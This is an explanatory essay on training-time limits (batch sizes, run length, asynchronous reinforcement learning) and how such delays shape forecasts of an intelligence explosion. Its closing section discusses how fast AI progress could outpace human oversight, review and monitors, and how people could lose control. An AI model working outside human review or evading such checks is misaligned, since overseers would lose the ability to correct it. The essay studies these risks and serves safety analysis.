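Raising the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of training steps by a factor of 5.5 and less than doubles the text needed. Raising it further, to ten times the critical size, cuts the remaining steps by less than half but takes 5.5 times as much text and arithmetic.

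Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, regardless of model size. A run with 100 times as much text can therefore use batches ten times as large, but it still needs ten times as many steps.

The critical batch size also changes during a run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training saved copies of two partly trained models with several batch sizes, to find the largest that did no harm. This size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens, both for the model with 1 billion weights and for the one with 7 billion. They then trained the smaller model again, doubling the batch whenever the critical size had grown enough. This took 43 per cent fewer steps and gave a slightly better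 model.

To finish sooner, a developer can also train a smaller model on more text, since each step is quicker and the extra text allows larger batches. In tests with large batches, Bergsma and colleagues found that models with 266 million weights, trained on 80 tokens per weight, needed less time and computation than models with 610 million weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight. They assumed that a model with twice as many weights takes twice as long per step. If chips could do all the arithmetic for a token at once, large models trained on less text would finish sooner.

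### How much training fits into three months

Larger models usually need more text and therefore more steps, so at some size the delays within each step begin to matter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a simulator to find that size. It can divide the work among chips by example, layer, part of each matrix or expert. For each size of training run, it searches for the smallest cluster that can finish within three months.

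Dividing each multiplication among more chips eventually leaves them waiting for data, as happens when a model generates text. On H100s, this begins to lower utilisation significantly when training a dense model takes about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Epoch AI's summary, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, puts the largest training run then known at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 400 times smaller.

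A company could go beyond 2 × 10²⁸ by buying more chips and accepting that they would often be idle. The delays within each step set a firmer limit. Suppose a model has N weights and its developer uses 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. The run needs 20N/B steps. If the model has L layers and each multiplication takes at least t seconds, a step takes at least 4Lt seconds, so

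training time ≥ 80 × N × L × t / B

With 100 layers, 9 microseconds per multiplication and batches of 4 million tokens, the largest model that can be trained in three months has about 430 trillion weights. Training takes about six operations per weight per token. At 20 tokens per weight, a model with N weights needs about 120N² operations, or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP for a model of this size.

Since N is proportional to the training time and the computation is proportional to N², a run that must finish in a third of the time can use only a ninth of the computation. The table applies this rule to shorter runs. Its last column assumes that the simulator's result of 2 × 10²⁸ also scales with the square of the training time, as it does in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula.

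| Length of run | Largest possible model | Most computation possible | Utilisation starts to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 430 trillion weights | 2 × 10³¹ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 1 month | 140 trillion | 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 1 week | 34 trillion | 1 × 10²⁹ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 day | 5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁴ |

By this estimate, a company with enough chips could have repeated the largest run of 2024 in a week without much loss of efficiency. According to Epoch AI, Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 16,000 chips for around two months, so finishing it in a week would have required about 140,000.

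The estimates are rough because an error in any of these quantities is squared. If the delay per multiplication were a third as long, the limit would be nine times higher. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought better connections between chips might raise the limit at most a hundredfold, and changes to the training method could raise it much more.

### Larger batches since 2024

The limit on computation grows with the square of the batch size, and developers now use batches far larger than the 4 million tokens in that calculation. The table's figures for older models come from *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) and *LIBRA* (2026), which describes a system that adjusts batch sizes during training.

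| Model | Year | Largest batch, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.2 million |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 16 million |
| MiniMax-01 | 2025 | 128 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 75.5 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 94.4 million |

Replacing 4 million with 94.4 million makes the largest possible model in the earlier table about 24 times larger and multiplies both of the table's FLOP figures by about 560. A one-week run could then use almost 8 × 10³¹ FLOP, more than the original limit for a three-month run.

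Part of this growth in batch size is expected when models train on more text. Epoch AI cites a 2024 rule from Zhang and colleagues for the batch size at which a run needs 20 per cent more text than the minimum. With this rule in the simulator, utilisation fell at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. For 33 trillion tokens of training text, the rule gives a batch of about 40 million tokens, less than half of what DeepSeek used.

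Some of the difference may be due to Muon, a newer method of turning gradients into weight changes, which DeepSeek used for most of the weights. *Muon* (2025) reports that the method needs 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens than the older standard, AdamW, and that this advantage holds or grows as batches get larger. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared the two on models with 30 and 72 billion weights and found that Muon's results kept improving with larger batches, while AdamW's did not.

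Developers are now likely to run out of money before these delays matter. At the rental prices of September 2024, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars. Time can still be the tighter limit for unusual training methods. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that reuses the same text many times and needs about 340 million update steps. Even at an optimistic 2.1 seconds each, these steps would take more than 22 years.

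### Why companies choose runs of several months

Epoch AI looked at 38 leading language models and found that training time had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, for a reason set out in *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022). A company that starts a very long run is stuck with the chips and algorithms it had at the beginning, so a competitor who starts later with better ones will overtake it.

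Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If it starts training x months before that date, it gets x months of training, but its methods and chips are worse by a factor of e^(−gx), where g is the monthly rate of progress. The product x × e^(−gx) is largest when x = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and chips give 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. Together these give about a 4-fold improvement each year. This makes g about 0.117, so the best length for the training run is 8.6 months.

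Faster progress makes shorter runs worthwhile. If algorithms became twice as efficient every month, the best run length under the same formula would be about six weeks. The three-month runs of the mid-2020s are therefore a poor guide to how long companies would train a model during an intelligence explosion.

### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

The first stage of training uses text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model has to produce its own training material by attempting tasks. For example, it might try to fix a bug in a program, and a test then scores the result. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in successful attempts.

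In the synchronous form of this training, the chips wait until every attempt in a batch has finished before they update the weights. If the longest attempt in each batch takes two hours, 1,000 updates take at least 83 days. More chips allow more attempts at once but don't shorten any of them, and faster token generation doesn't shorten the waits for tools.

A few slow attempts can hold up all the others. *WAR* (2026) cites a finding that the longest response in a batch can be tens of times longer than the median. If the median attempt took six minutes and the longest two hours, half the attempts would finish in the first twentieth of the time. Many of the chips would then sit idle until the slow attempts finished.

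In asynchronous training, some chips make attempts continuously while others update the weights with whichever attempts have finished, so updates don't have to wait for the rest. Many methods judge an attempt by comparing it with several others at the same task, which means waiting for the whole group to finish. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) removes this delay too, by making only one attempt per task and learning from it as soon as it ends.

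The drawback is that the model learns from out-of-date attempts. If an attempt lasts two hours and the weights change every ten minutes, the model has changed 12 times by the end. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that allowing a longer lag slowed learning early in training. The lag builds up while an attempt is running and while the finished attempt waits for the trainer to use it. Better scheduling can remove only the lag from waiting.

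A long enough lag can ruin the training. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent ten days reproducing a published experiment on this problem. Training collapsed beyond a certain lag for models of two sizes, but it stayed stable with a correction. Such corrections compare how likely the old and new models were to produce each token. If the old model gave a token a probability of 20 per cent and the new one gives it 40, the token counts twice as much.

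The correction can't fully repair an old attempt. Suppose the old model opened the wrong file and spent an hour editing it, while the new model would have opened a different one. Reweighting the edits doesn't show what the new model would have done with the right file. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that drops tokens when the two probabilities are too far apart but keeps the rest of the attempt.

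Asynchronous training has moved from experiments into the training of large models. *APRIL* (2025) still called fully asynchronous systems largely experimental, but the developers of Solar Open 2 used one to train their model in 2026. Other training methods may suffer less from the lag. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026) tested a method that tries random changes to the weights, but only with one model, one environment and artificial delays.

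Even asynchronous training has a minimum length. If a run needs U updates, its attempts last h hours, and an attempt becomes useless after k further updates, those k updates can't take less than h hours. The whole run then takes at least

U × h / k

With 1,000 updates, two-hour attempts and a permitted lag of eight updates, the minimum is a little over ten days instead of 83. But if each attempt took a week, perhaps because the model had to run an experiment, the minimum would be 875 days. To shorten that, developers would have to use fewer updates, tolerate a longer lag, or break week-long tasks into shorter ones that they could score separately.

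Many delays in reinforcement learning can be reduced. In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, an agent reproducing an experiment on lag started with a setup that took 958 seconds per update. A stronger model suggested possible causes, a worker model tested them, and within one session they had cut the time to 180 seconds. Larger batches can also help. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that generating twice as many attempts on the same chips can take less than twice as long, although learning from them takes roughly twice the work.

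### The retraining objection

The need to train new models is a common objection to a very fast software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms with a fixed stock of chips. However quickly they invent a better training algorithm, it can't make them smarter until someone has trained a new model with it. Tom Davidson considers this objection in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as a rough research note.

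Davidson answers that better algorithms can also shorten training. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. He estimates that, without retraining, software would have to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubled, and that retraining adds a sixth doubling, which is used to halve the length of the training run.

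Suppose a new generation takes 12 months of research and 3 months of training. After five doublings, the research takes 6 months, so the whole cycle takes 9. The sixth doubling cuts training to 1.5 months and the cycle to 7.5 months, half of the original 15. If training always took 3 months, the cycle could never fall below 3 months, a fifth of its original length.

Retraining therefore makes acceleration take about 20 per cent longer, because it takes six doublings instead of five to double the pace of progress. Retraining matters more when progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling were otherwise enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number to two.

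Davidson assumes that training takes about three months and that leading models come out one to two years apart. If the gap were shorter, training would take up more of each cycle and the objection would be stronger. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra by 1 October, but models released a few months apart don't have to come from separate training runs. Work on one model can also overlap with training another. Davidson's calculation leaves out this overlap, which makes it somewhat pessimistic.

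### Davidson's simulation

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model of what happens after AI takes over all AI research. It starts with an AI trained for 100 days with 10²⁹ FLOP, and algorithms initially double in efficiency about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in 2025. In one version, every improvement takes effect immediately, while in the other, half of the computing power goes to research and half to continuous training.

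Improvements take effect slowly in the second version because the first 100 days of training make up so much of the total. After 60 days, each new training operation is worth four of the original ones, yet the total has risen only from 10²⁹ to 1.6 × 10²⁹. It reaches 2.5 × 10²⁹ after 100 days and 1.3 × 10³⁰ after 200.

The table gives the number of months until capability becomes infinite in the model. This can happen in finite time because each doubling is quicker than the last, just as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on never exceeds 2. Real systems would reach some other limit first.

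| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run took 100 days | First run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion last about three times as long if the first run took 100 days, and two to two and a half times as long if it took 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have already become shorter or companies can gain a lot without retraining.

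These delays are much larger than 20 per cent because the simulation begins with a long training run and very fast research. The simpler calculation assumes that companies have already been shortening their runs. Runs have actually been getting longer, which supports the simulation. But companies had little reason to shorten them while progress was slow, and if algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, the best length would be about six weeks. If automation is gradual, a delay between the two results seems most likely. If it comes suddenly, companies would be left with the long runs they had planned.

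The simulation optimistically adds new training to the old total, as if the model kept everything it had learned. A company that had to start from scratch with half of its chips and the original algorithms would need 200 days to match the first model. With algorithms four times as efficient, it would need 50 days.

Both calculations also assume that companies can keep shortening their training runs. By the formula for the minimum time, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP takes at least six days with batches of 4 million tokens, or about six hours with batches as large as DeepSeek's. With the larger batches, utilisation would start to fall once runs were down to eight or nine days. A 100-day run could be halved more than three times before reaching that point. At six doublings of software efficiency for each halving, algorithms would by then be about a million times as efficient, so this limit would come late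 in the explosion.

Reinforcement learning could limit the speedup much earlier. Suppose 70 of the 100 days are ordinary training and the other 30 are mostly spent waiting for long attempts to finish. Halving the computation would shorten the run only to 65 days. To halve the whole run, researchers would also need to reduce the number of updates or the length of the attempts, and a more efficient network does not necessarily do either.

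### Improving AI without a full training run

Companies can sometimes continue training an existing model instead of starting over. This keeps what the model has already learned, so adding a skill may take days instead of months. It works less well for changes to the network's basic design, because the old weights may not fit the new design. The new model can learn from the old one's outputs, but this also requires a training run.

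Other improvements need little or no training. Davidson lists better prompts, better use of tools, and storing weights in fewer bits, and he thinks fine-tuning (a short extra period of training) might also count. Similarly, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to improve its own draft model without changing the main model. If gains like these were large enough, the column without retraining would be the better guide, and the middle case would take 5 months instead of 16. Nobody knows how much improvement they could bring before a company needed a new model.

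Researchers can also test ideas on small models and save the full run for the ideas that work. If a full run takes 100 days, a run with a thousandth of the computation takes 2.4 hours on the same chips. Researchers could also divide the cluster into a thousand parts and test a thousand ideas in 100 days. Bergsma and colleagues used small runs to predict the best value of a training setting, and the prediction held for a run with about 1,000 times as much computation as the smallest one.

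Such predictions aren't always reliable. The usual shortcut for estimating the critical batch size is to measure how much the gradient varies between examples, a method OpenAI's report on GPT-3 mentions. Merrill and colleagues found that its estimates were several orders of magnitude lower than direct measurements. A developer who trusted them would have used far smaller batches than necessary and taken many more steps. With enough chips, an AI could run thousands of small experiments to find such errors. But some changes may help small models and not large ones, and finding those would still take a large training run.

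## What the delays imply for the pace of an intelligence explosion

Forecasts of how long an intelligence explosion would take range from days to decades. The shortest come from an argument that assumes no delays. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls it the speed explosion and quotes a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published in 1996.

Suppose that chip designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. If AIs as capable as people take over, the first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year, the next six months, and so on. The total is

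2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

and after four years the speed would be infinite.

Neither a speed explosion nor an intelligence explosion requires the other, but Chalmers points out that they would work well together. If each generation were also 10 per cent more intelligent, intelligence too would pass every finite level within the four years. He accepts that physics rules this out, but argues that speed and intelligence could still go far beyond the human level in a short time. Yudkowsky later marked his essay obsolete.

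The argument goes back to an AI researcher, Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He described the growth of a research community made up of people and AIs with two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the community, which starts at 1, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. Solomonoff chose A so that a community of size 1 would double x every four years. The equations form a loop in which spending adds researchers, more researchers bring down the price of computing faster, and cheaper computing lets the same money buy more researchers.

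In Solomonoff's model, the research community becomes infinitely large at a finite date for any positive R, which measures yearly spending on AI researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting prices buys as many AI researchers as there were researchers to begin with, and the date is 4.6 years away. With a tenth of that spending it is 11.1 years away, and with a hundredth it is 21.5 years away. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, because equations that produce one have usually stopped being valid by then. He expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold during the 11 years in the second case.

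In his equations, AI researchers become cheaper and more numerous, but they don't have to think faster. He does assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress, which later forecasters doubt.

### Adding a delay that thinking can't shorten

In Yudkowsky's version, a finished design becomes a working computer immediately. In reality, a factory takes about three months to make an advanced chip. If every doubling includes a delay of d years, the time needed for n doublings is

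4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) + n × d

| Doublings | Speed, compared with the start | Without delay | With a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 24 months | 27 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 46.5 months | 61.5 months |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 48 months | 78 months |
| 17 | about 130,000 times | 48 months | 99 months |

With the delay, the speed never becomes infinite. By the fifth doubling, the AIs think for only six weeks and then wait three months for the chips. After that, the pace settles at about four doublings a year.

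That is still eight times the original pace, and speed would grow 16-fold every year. Sandberg estimates that computers switch about 100,000 times more slowly than physics allows, which leaves room for about 17 doublings. Because the first few are slower, all 17 would take a little over eight years.

### How long a generation takes

Most forecasts now concern better algorithms on existing chips, which need no factory but have delays of their own. Suppose that a new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop. Researchers spend eight months thinking, which includes designing the model and writing its code. Training takes three months, and waiting for outside results takes one. If thinking becomes s times faster, the generation takes

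8/s + 3 + 1 months

| Speed of thinking | Thinking | Training and waiting | Whole generation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 8 months | 4 months | 12 months | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 0.8 | 4 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 100 times faster | 0.08 | 4 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 times faster | 0.008 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Faster thinking can speed up a task that is two-thirds thinking by at most a factor of 3, according to Amdahl's law. At a hundred times human speed, the thinking takes about two and a half days per generation. Making it ten times faster again would save about two days, while halving the training time would save a month and a half.

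A company could release models more often by working on one generation while it trained another. With very fast thinking, it could then release a model every three months instead of every four. But the AIs designing the next model would not have the help of the one still in training, so each generation would benefit less from the one before it.

### A floor that stays and a floor that shrinks

Each generation takes at least four months, the time needed for training and waiting. If that minimum never changes, the company gets at most three generations a year, or 30 in ten years, however fast its AIs think.

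Progress could still be rapid. If each generation doubled the efficiency of the algorithms, three generations a year would make them eight times as efficient. But the pace would keep accelerating only if each generation brought a larger improvement than the one before. Faster thinking might achieve this for a while, since a mind running a thousand times faster than a person could fit 333 years of thought into the four months between generations. How much that helps depends on how far the AIs can get before they need the next result.

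The outcome changes if each generation shortens the floor for the next. If every floor is q times as long as the one before, with q less than 1, the floors add up to

F × (1 + q + q² + ...) = F / (1 − q)

where F is the first floor. With a first floor of four months, an unlimited number of generations would fit into 40 months if each floor were 10 per cent shorter than the last. They would fit into 20 months if it were 20 per cent shorter, and into eight months if it were half as long.

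At some point, nobody could shorten the floor any further. If that limit were one week and each floor were 20 per cent shorter than the last, the company would get through 13 generations in about 19 months and then continue at no more than one a week. That is at most 52 a year, compared with one a year when people did the thinking.

This works only if every part of the floor shrinks. If training time halves with each generation but the month of waiting stays, the floor goes from 4 months to 2.5, 1.75 and 1.4. It never falls below one month, so the company gets at most 12 generations a year.

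There is good evidence that training can get faster without new chips. The Decoder reported that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. But the contest kept the same standard throughout, while AI companies have usually used such gains to train better models rather than to finish sooner. Waits for people, factories and living cells are harder to shorten, so the pace of an intelligence explosion depends heavily on how many of its steps need them.

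### Compute as a bottleneck

Even if every delay could shrink, a shortage of chips might hold progress back. AI researchers find out what works largely by running experiments. If a company has enough chips to run 100 large experiments a month, its researchers can run only 100, even if they think a million times faster than humans.

Tom Davidson examines this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses a formula from economics for how well one input can replace another:

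Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power, L is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and α is the weight given to computing, which Davidson sets at one half. The number ρ describes how easily thinking can replace computing. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, the pace can't exceed 2^(1/|ρ|), even with unlimited thinking. The table also gives the formula's result for 900 times as much thinking.

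| ρ | Pace with 900 times as much thinking | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 3.7 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 30 | no limit |

With ρ at −1, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a task that is half thinking. As ρ approaches 0, researchers can make up for scarce computing by thinking harder, for example by choosing better experiments or stopping bad ones early.

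Epoch AI argued that ρ might be about −0.4, the value economists found for labour and capital in American manufacturing. On that basis, it expected a software intelligence explosion to stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15.

Davidson thinks these estimates are weak evidence about AI research. Economists usually see the ratio of labour to capital change by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Their data also cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods, firms find new ways to use plentiful labour, and fast AIs might make similar changes to their research in days or weeks.

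Davidson also argues that research needs experiments more than computing power as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and the chips can't run any more of those. Davidson answers that such experiments have become rarer over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, but algorithms kept improving.

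That record counts against the sceptic's reply, but researchers had more computing power every year of that decade, so the record doesn't show how well they would do with a fixed amount. Davidson's preferred range for ρ, between −0.2 and 0, also depends on his judgement that a ceiling below about 30 times the present pace is implausible. He formed that judgement partly by talking to AI researchers, none of whom has worked with unlimited help.

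Within his range, a shortage of chips would matter little at first but a great deal once the amount of thinking had grown about 100,000-fold. He defines a software intelligence explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) within a year and without new hardware. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that this will happen despite the bottleneck.

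### A forecast of the whole explosion

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated how fast an explosion might go. Their simulation starts when AI takes over all the research at a company. The company replaces each human researcher with 30 AIs of equal ability that each think 30 times faster, which makes 900 times as much thinking. The number of chips stays constant.

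Davidson and Houlden estimate that software would at first improve between 2 and 32 times faster than it did from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. Most of their methods, which included surveys of AI researchers, gave figures from 10 to 28. They chose a lower median partly because weaker AIs would already have found the easiest improvements.

What happens next depends on r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if r is above 1, because below that, improvements get harder to find faster than the AIs get better at finding them. The best data, from computer vision, give an r of about 1.4. Five adjustments, several of them guesses, raise this to 4 and then lower it to 1.2. Given a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around that estimate, r has about a 60 per cent chance of exceeding 1.

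The simulation also caps software efficiency at between a million and 10¹⁶ times its starting level, and r falls as software approaches the cap. The simulation estimates the chance that several years of progress, at recent rates, would happen in a short time.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

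Davidson and Houlden say that at most the first digit of the 57 per cent estimate should be taken seriously. The estimate also depends much more on the initial speed-up than on any later acceleration. They assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so making three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times faster than before. Under their assumptions, the initial speed-up has a 60 per cent chance of being that large.

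Later acceleration is slight in the median case. In the model, each doubling of software produces p × (1 − 1/r) doublings of the pace, where p measures the benefit of adding researchers in parallel and has a median of 0.3. With r at 1.2, that comes to 0.05, so software would have to double 20 times for the pace to double once. With r at 2.5, it would have to double five or six times. The ten-year result therefore requires a distant limit on software, as well as a high r, a large initial speed-up, or both.

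A version in which training runs get shorter as research speeds up gave almost the same results. In another version, where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32 per cent. Davidson and Houlden attribute the increase to the more optimistic values they used for r and the limit on software.

Other forecasters expect either a smaller explosion or a faster one. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that an explosion would make algorithms even ten times as efficient. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculated that the scenario *AI 2027* predicted a faster explosion than about 80 per cent of their simulations. Bostrom found a transition of days or weeks plausible in 2014, before there was any record of progress in large language models to extrapolate from.

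### More researchers or faster ones

Davidson and Houlden estimate that making researchers think faster speeds up progress much more than increasing their number by the same factor. In the simple economic model behind one of their estimates, the pace of progress grows with the square root of thinking speed, because research labour and computing power have equal weight. The number of researchers has an exponent of only 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6), because researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

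Thirty times as many researchers would therefore speed up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, while researchers who think 30 times faster would speed it up by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. To match the faster researchers, a company would need about 290 times as many ordinary ones. To match researchers who think 1,000 times faster, it would need 100,000 times as many.

Solomonoff's equations include no such reduction, so 30 times as many researchers make progress 30 times as fast. He came close to the later view in an afterthought to his paper, where he remarked that two experts are better in the same head than in the same room.

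The 5.5-fold gain from faster thinking is larger than the 2.8-fold gain in the generation model, where a 30-fold speed-up shortens 12 months to 4.3. The gains differ because the generation model assumes that researchers do the same work sooner and then wait, while the economic model lets them use the extra thinking to get more out of each experiment. The economic model also puts no ceiling on the gain, so it becomes less believable at very high speeds, when researchers would have worked out everything they could from their existing results.

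### What the evidence from 2026 shows

AI was already speeding up parts of AI research in 2026. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out whether that was enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. By this they mean that AI progress would keep getting faster even if the number of people, chips and other outside resources stopped growing. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

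return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort. Both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. On that scale, the response of capability to algorithms is about 6.5. The remaining number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, which requires each extra point on the index to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent.

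For example, if algorithms become twice as efficient, capability rises by about 4.5 points. Each point raises research productivity by 9 per cent, so research becomes about 1.5 times as productive, which eventually makes algorithms another 1.5 times as efficient. The next round adds a factor of 1.27, and later rounds add less and less. The total gain, including the original doubling, levels off at a little over fivefold. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each doubling would have to lead to at least another doubling.

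The estimate of 9 per cent has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The threshold is also uncertain. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year but cite another estimate of ten times. At ten times, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold would be about 7 per cent, and the condition would already hold. Research effort may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

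Two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" in a July 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. They are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Nobody has measured ρ well for AI research either, and an attempt cited by Cunningham and colleagues was inconclusive.

Most of the direct evidence on productivity comes from people's own estimates. Technical workers surveyed by METR said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported about 4 times for its own staff. By another count, engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

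None of these figures measures the pace of AI progress. In the generation model, making the thinking four times faster shortens 12 months to six, which only doubles the pace. Lines of code are an even weaker guide, since an engineer can write more code without learning anything new. Spending on AI measures effort rather than results. An OpenAI chart that Willison describes shows the median researcher's use of AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day by late August.

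AI agents working alone have so far achieved less. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a late record in the NanoGPT speedrun, and The Decoder reported that they made only small contributions. People had needed about 16 hours of work for each one per cent of extra speed, and had spent most of that time on ideas that failed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones.

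If agents improve some parts of AI much faster than others, progress could come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that runs two processes. If both use the same amount of compute and AI makes one of them need a thousand times less, the system's total compute only halves. Progress then stalls until AI also learns to improve the other process.

### Slower loops through money and chips

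If software alone can't sustain an acceleration, new hardware could still keep it going. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, and AI can also help design better ones. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of these economic feedback loops add to that of the software loop. They estimate the software loop's strength at about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4 for the acceleration to sustain itself.

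Each round of these loops has a much longer minimum time. A better chip design can't lead to a better model until a factory has made the chips and a company has trained the model on them. If making the chips takes three months, and training and waiting take four, each round takes at least seven months. If the extra chips need a new factory, which takes about three years to build, a round takes more than three and a half years, so only two can be completed in a decade.

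Companies don't have to wait for a full round to get more computing power, because they are already buying chips. The total stock grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The stock would therefore roughly triple even during a software explosion that lasted one year, unless something interrupted production. Davidson and Houlden leave this growth out, which makes their forecast somewhat conservative.

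### What a given pace leaves for human oversight

The forecast leaves out another delay, and this omission makes it less cautious. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses the research to understand what the AIs have done, check that it is safe or assess the legal risk, all of which people would have to do at their usual speed.

Sandberg calls the difference in speed between a computer system and the people who control it a "cybernetic gap". If the gap is too large, the controllers act on old information, so they respond too late and overcorrect. He calls the difference in speed between computers and human society an "ethical gap". This gap makes it hard to decide what goals the systems should pursue. The table shows how much AI progress would occur, at recent rates, while people acted.

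| What people do | At 3 times the recent pace | At 10 times the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Take a week to arrange a meeting | 3 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Spend a month testing a model | 3 months | 10 months |
| Take two years to pass a law | 6 years | 20 years |

An explosion that lasted only a year would end before the law came into force. Day-to-day supervision would be difficult too. If staff went home for 15 hours, an AI thinking 30 times faster than a person would do as much thinking in that time as a person does in 450 hours, or about 11 working weeks.

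Sandberg gives a similar example from nuclear war. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just enough time for the two governments to talk. Between Islamabad and Delhi it takes about five minutes, which leaves almost no time to find out whether a launch was an accident.

People could also add a delay on purpose. If every generation of AI needed a month of human review before it could work on its successor, no company could complete more than 12 generations a year. With the four-month floor and thinking a hundred times faster, the review would lengthen a generation from 4.1 months to 5.1. With a one-week floor, it would make each generation about four times as long. As the other steps get faster, review takes up a larger share of each generation, and the temptation to drop it grows.

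Competition strengthens that temptation. Sandberg cites a model in which several teams race to build a powerful AI and safety work slows each team down. The teams tend to produce unsafe AI, and the danger grows when they know how far their rivals have got.

Automatic controls can act faster than people. Stock exchanges, for example, use circuit-breakers that stop trading when prices move in ways specified in advance. Such controls work only if someone has chosen the right thing to measure. A poor choice causes false alarms or lets a new kind of failure through, and Sandberg warns that the controls can then create a false sense of security. Using one AI to supervise another has the same weakness, because people would have to check that the supervisor was doing what they wanted.

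Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that AI systems able to build their own successors might make people more likely to lose control, and concludes that securing and monitoring such systems would become much more important.

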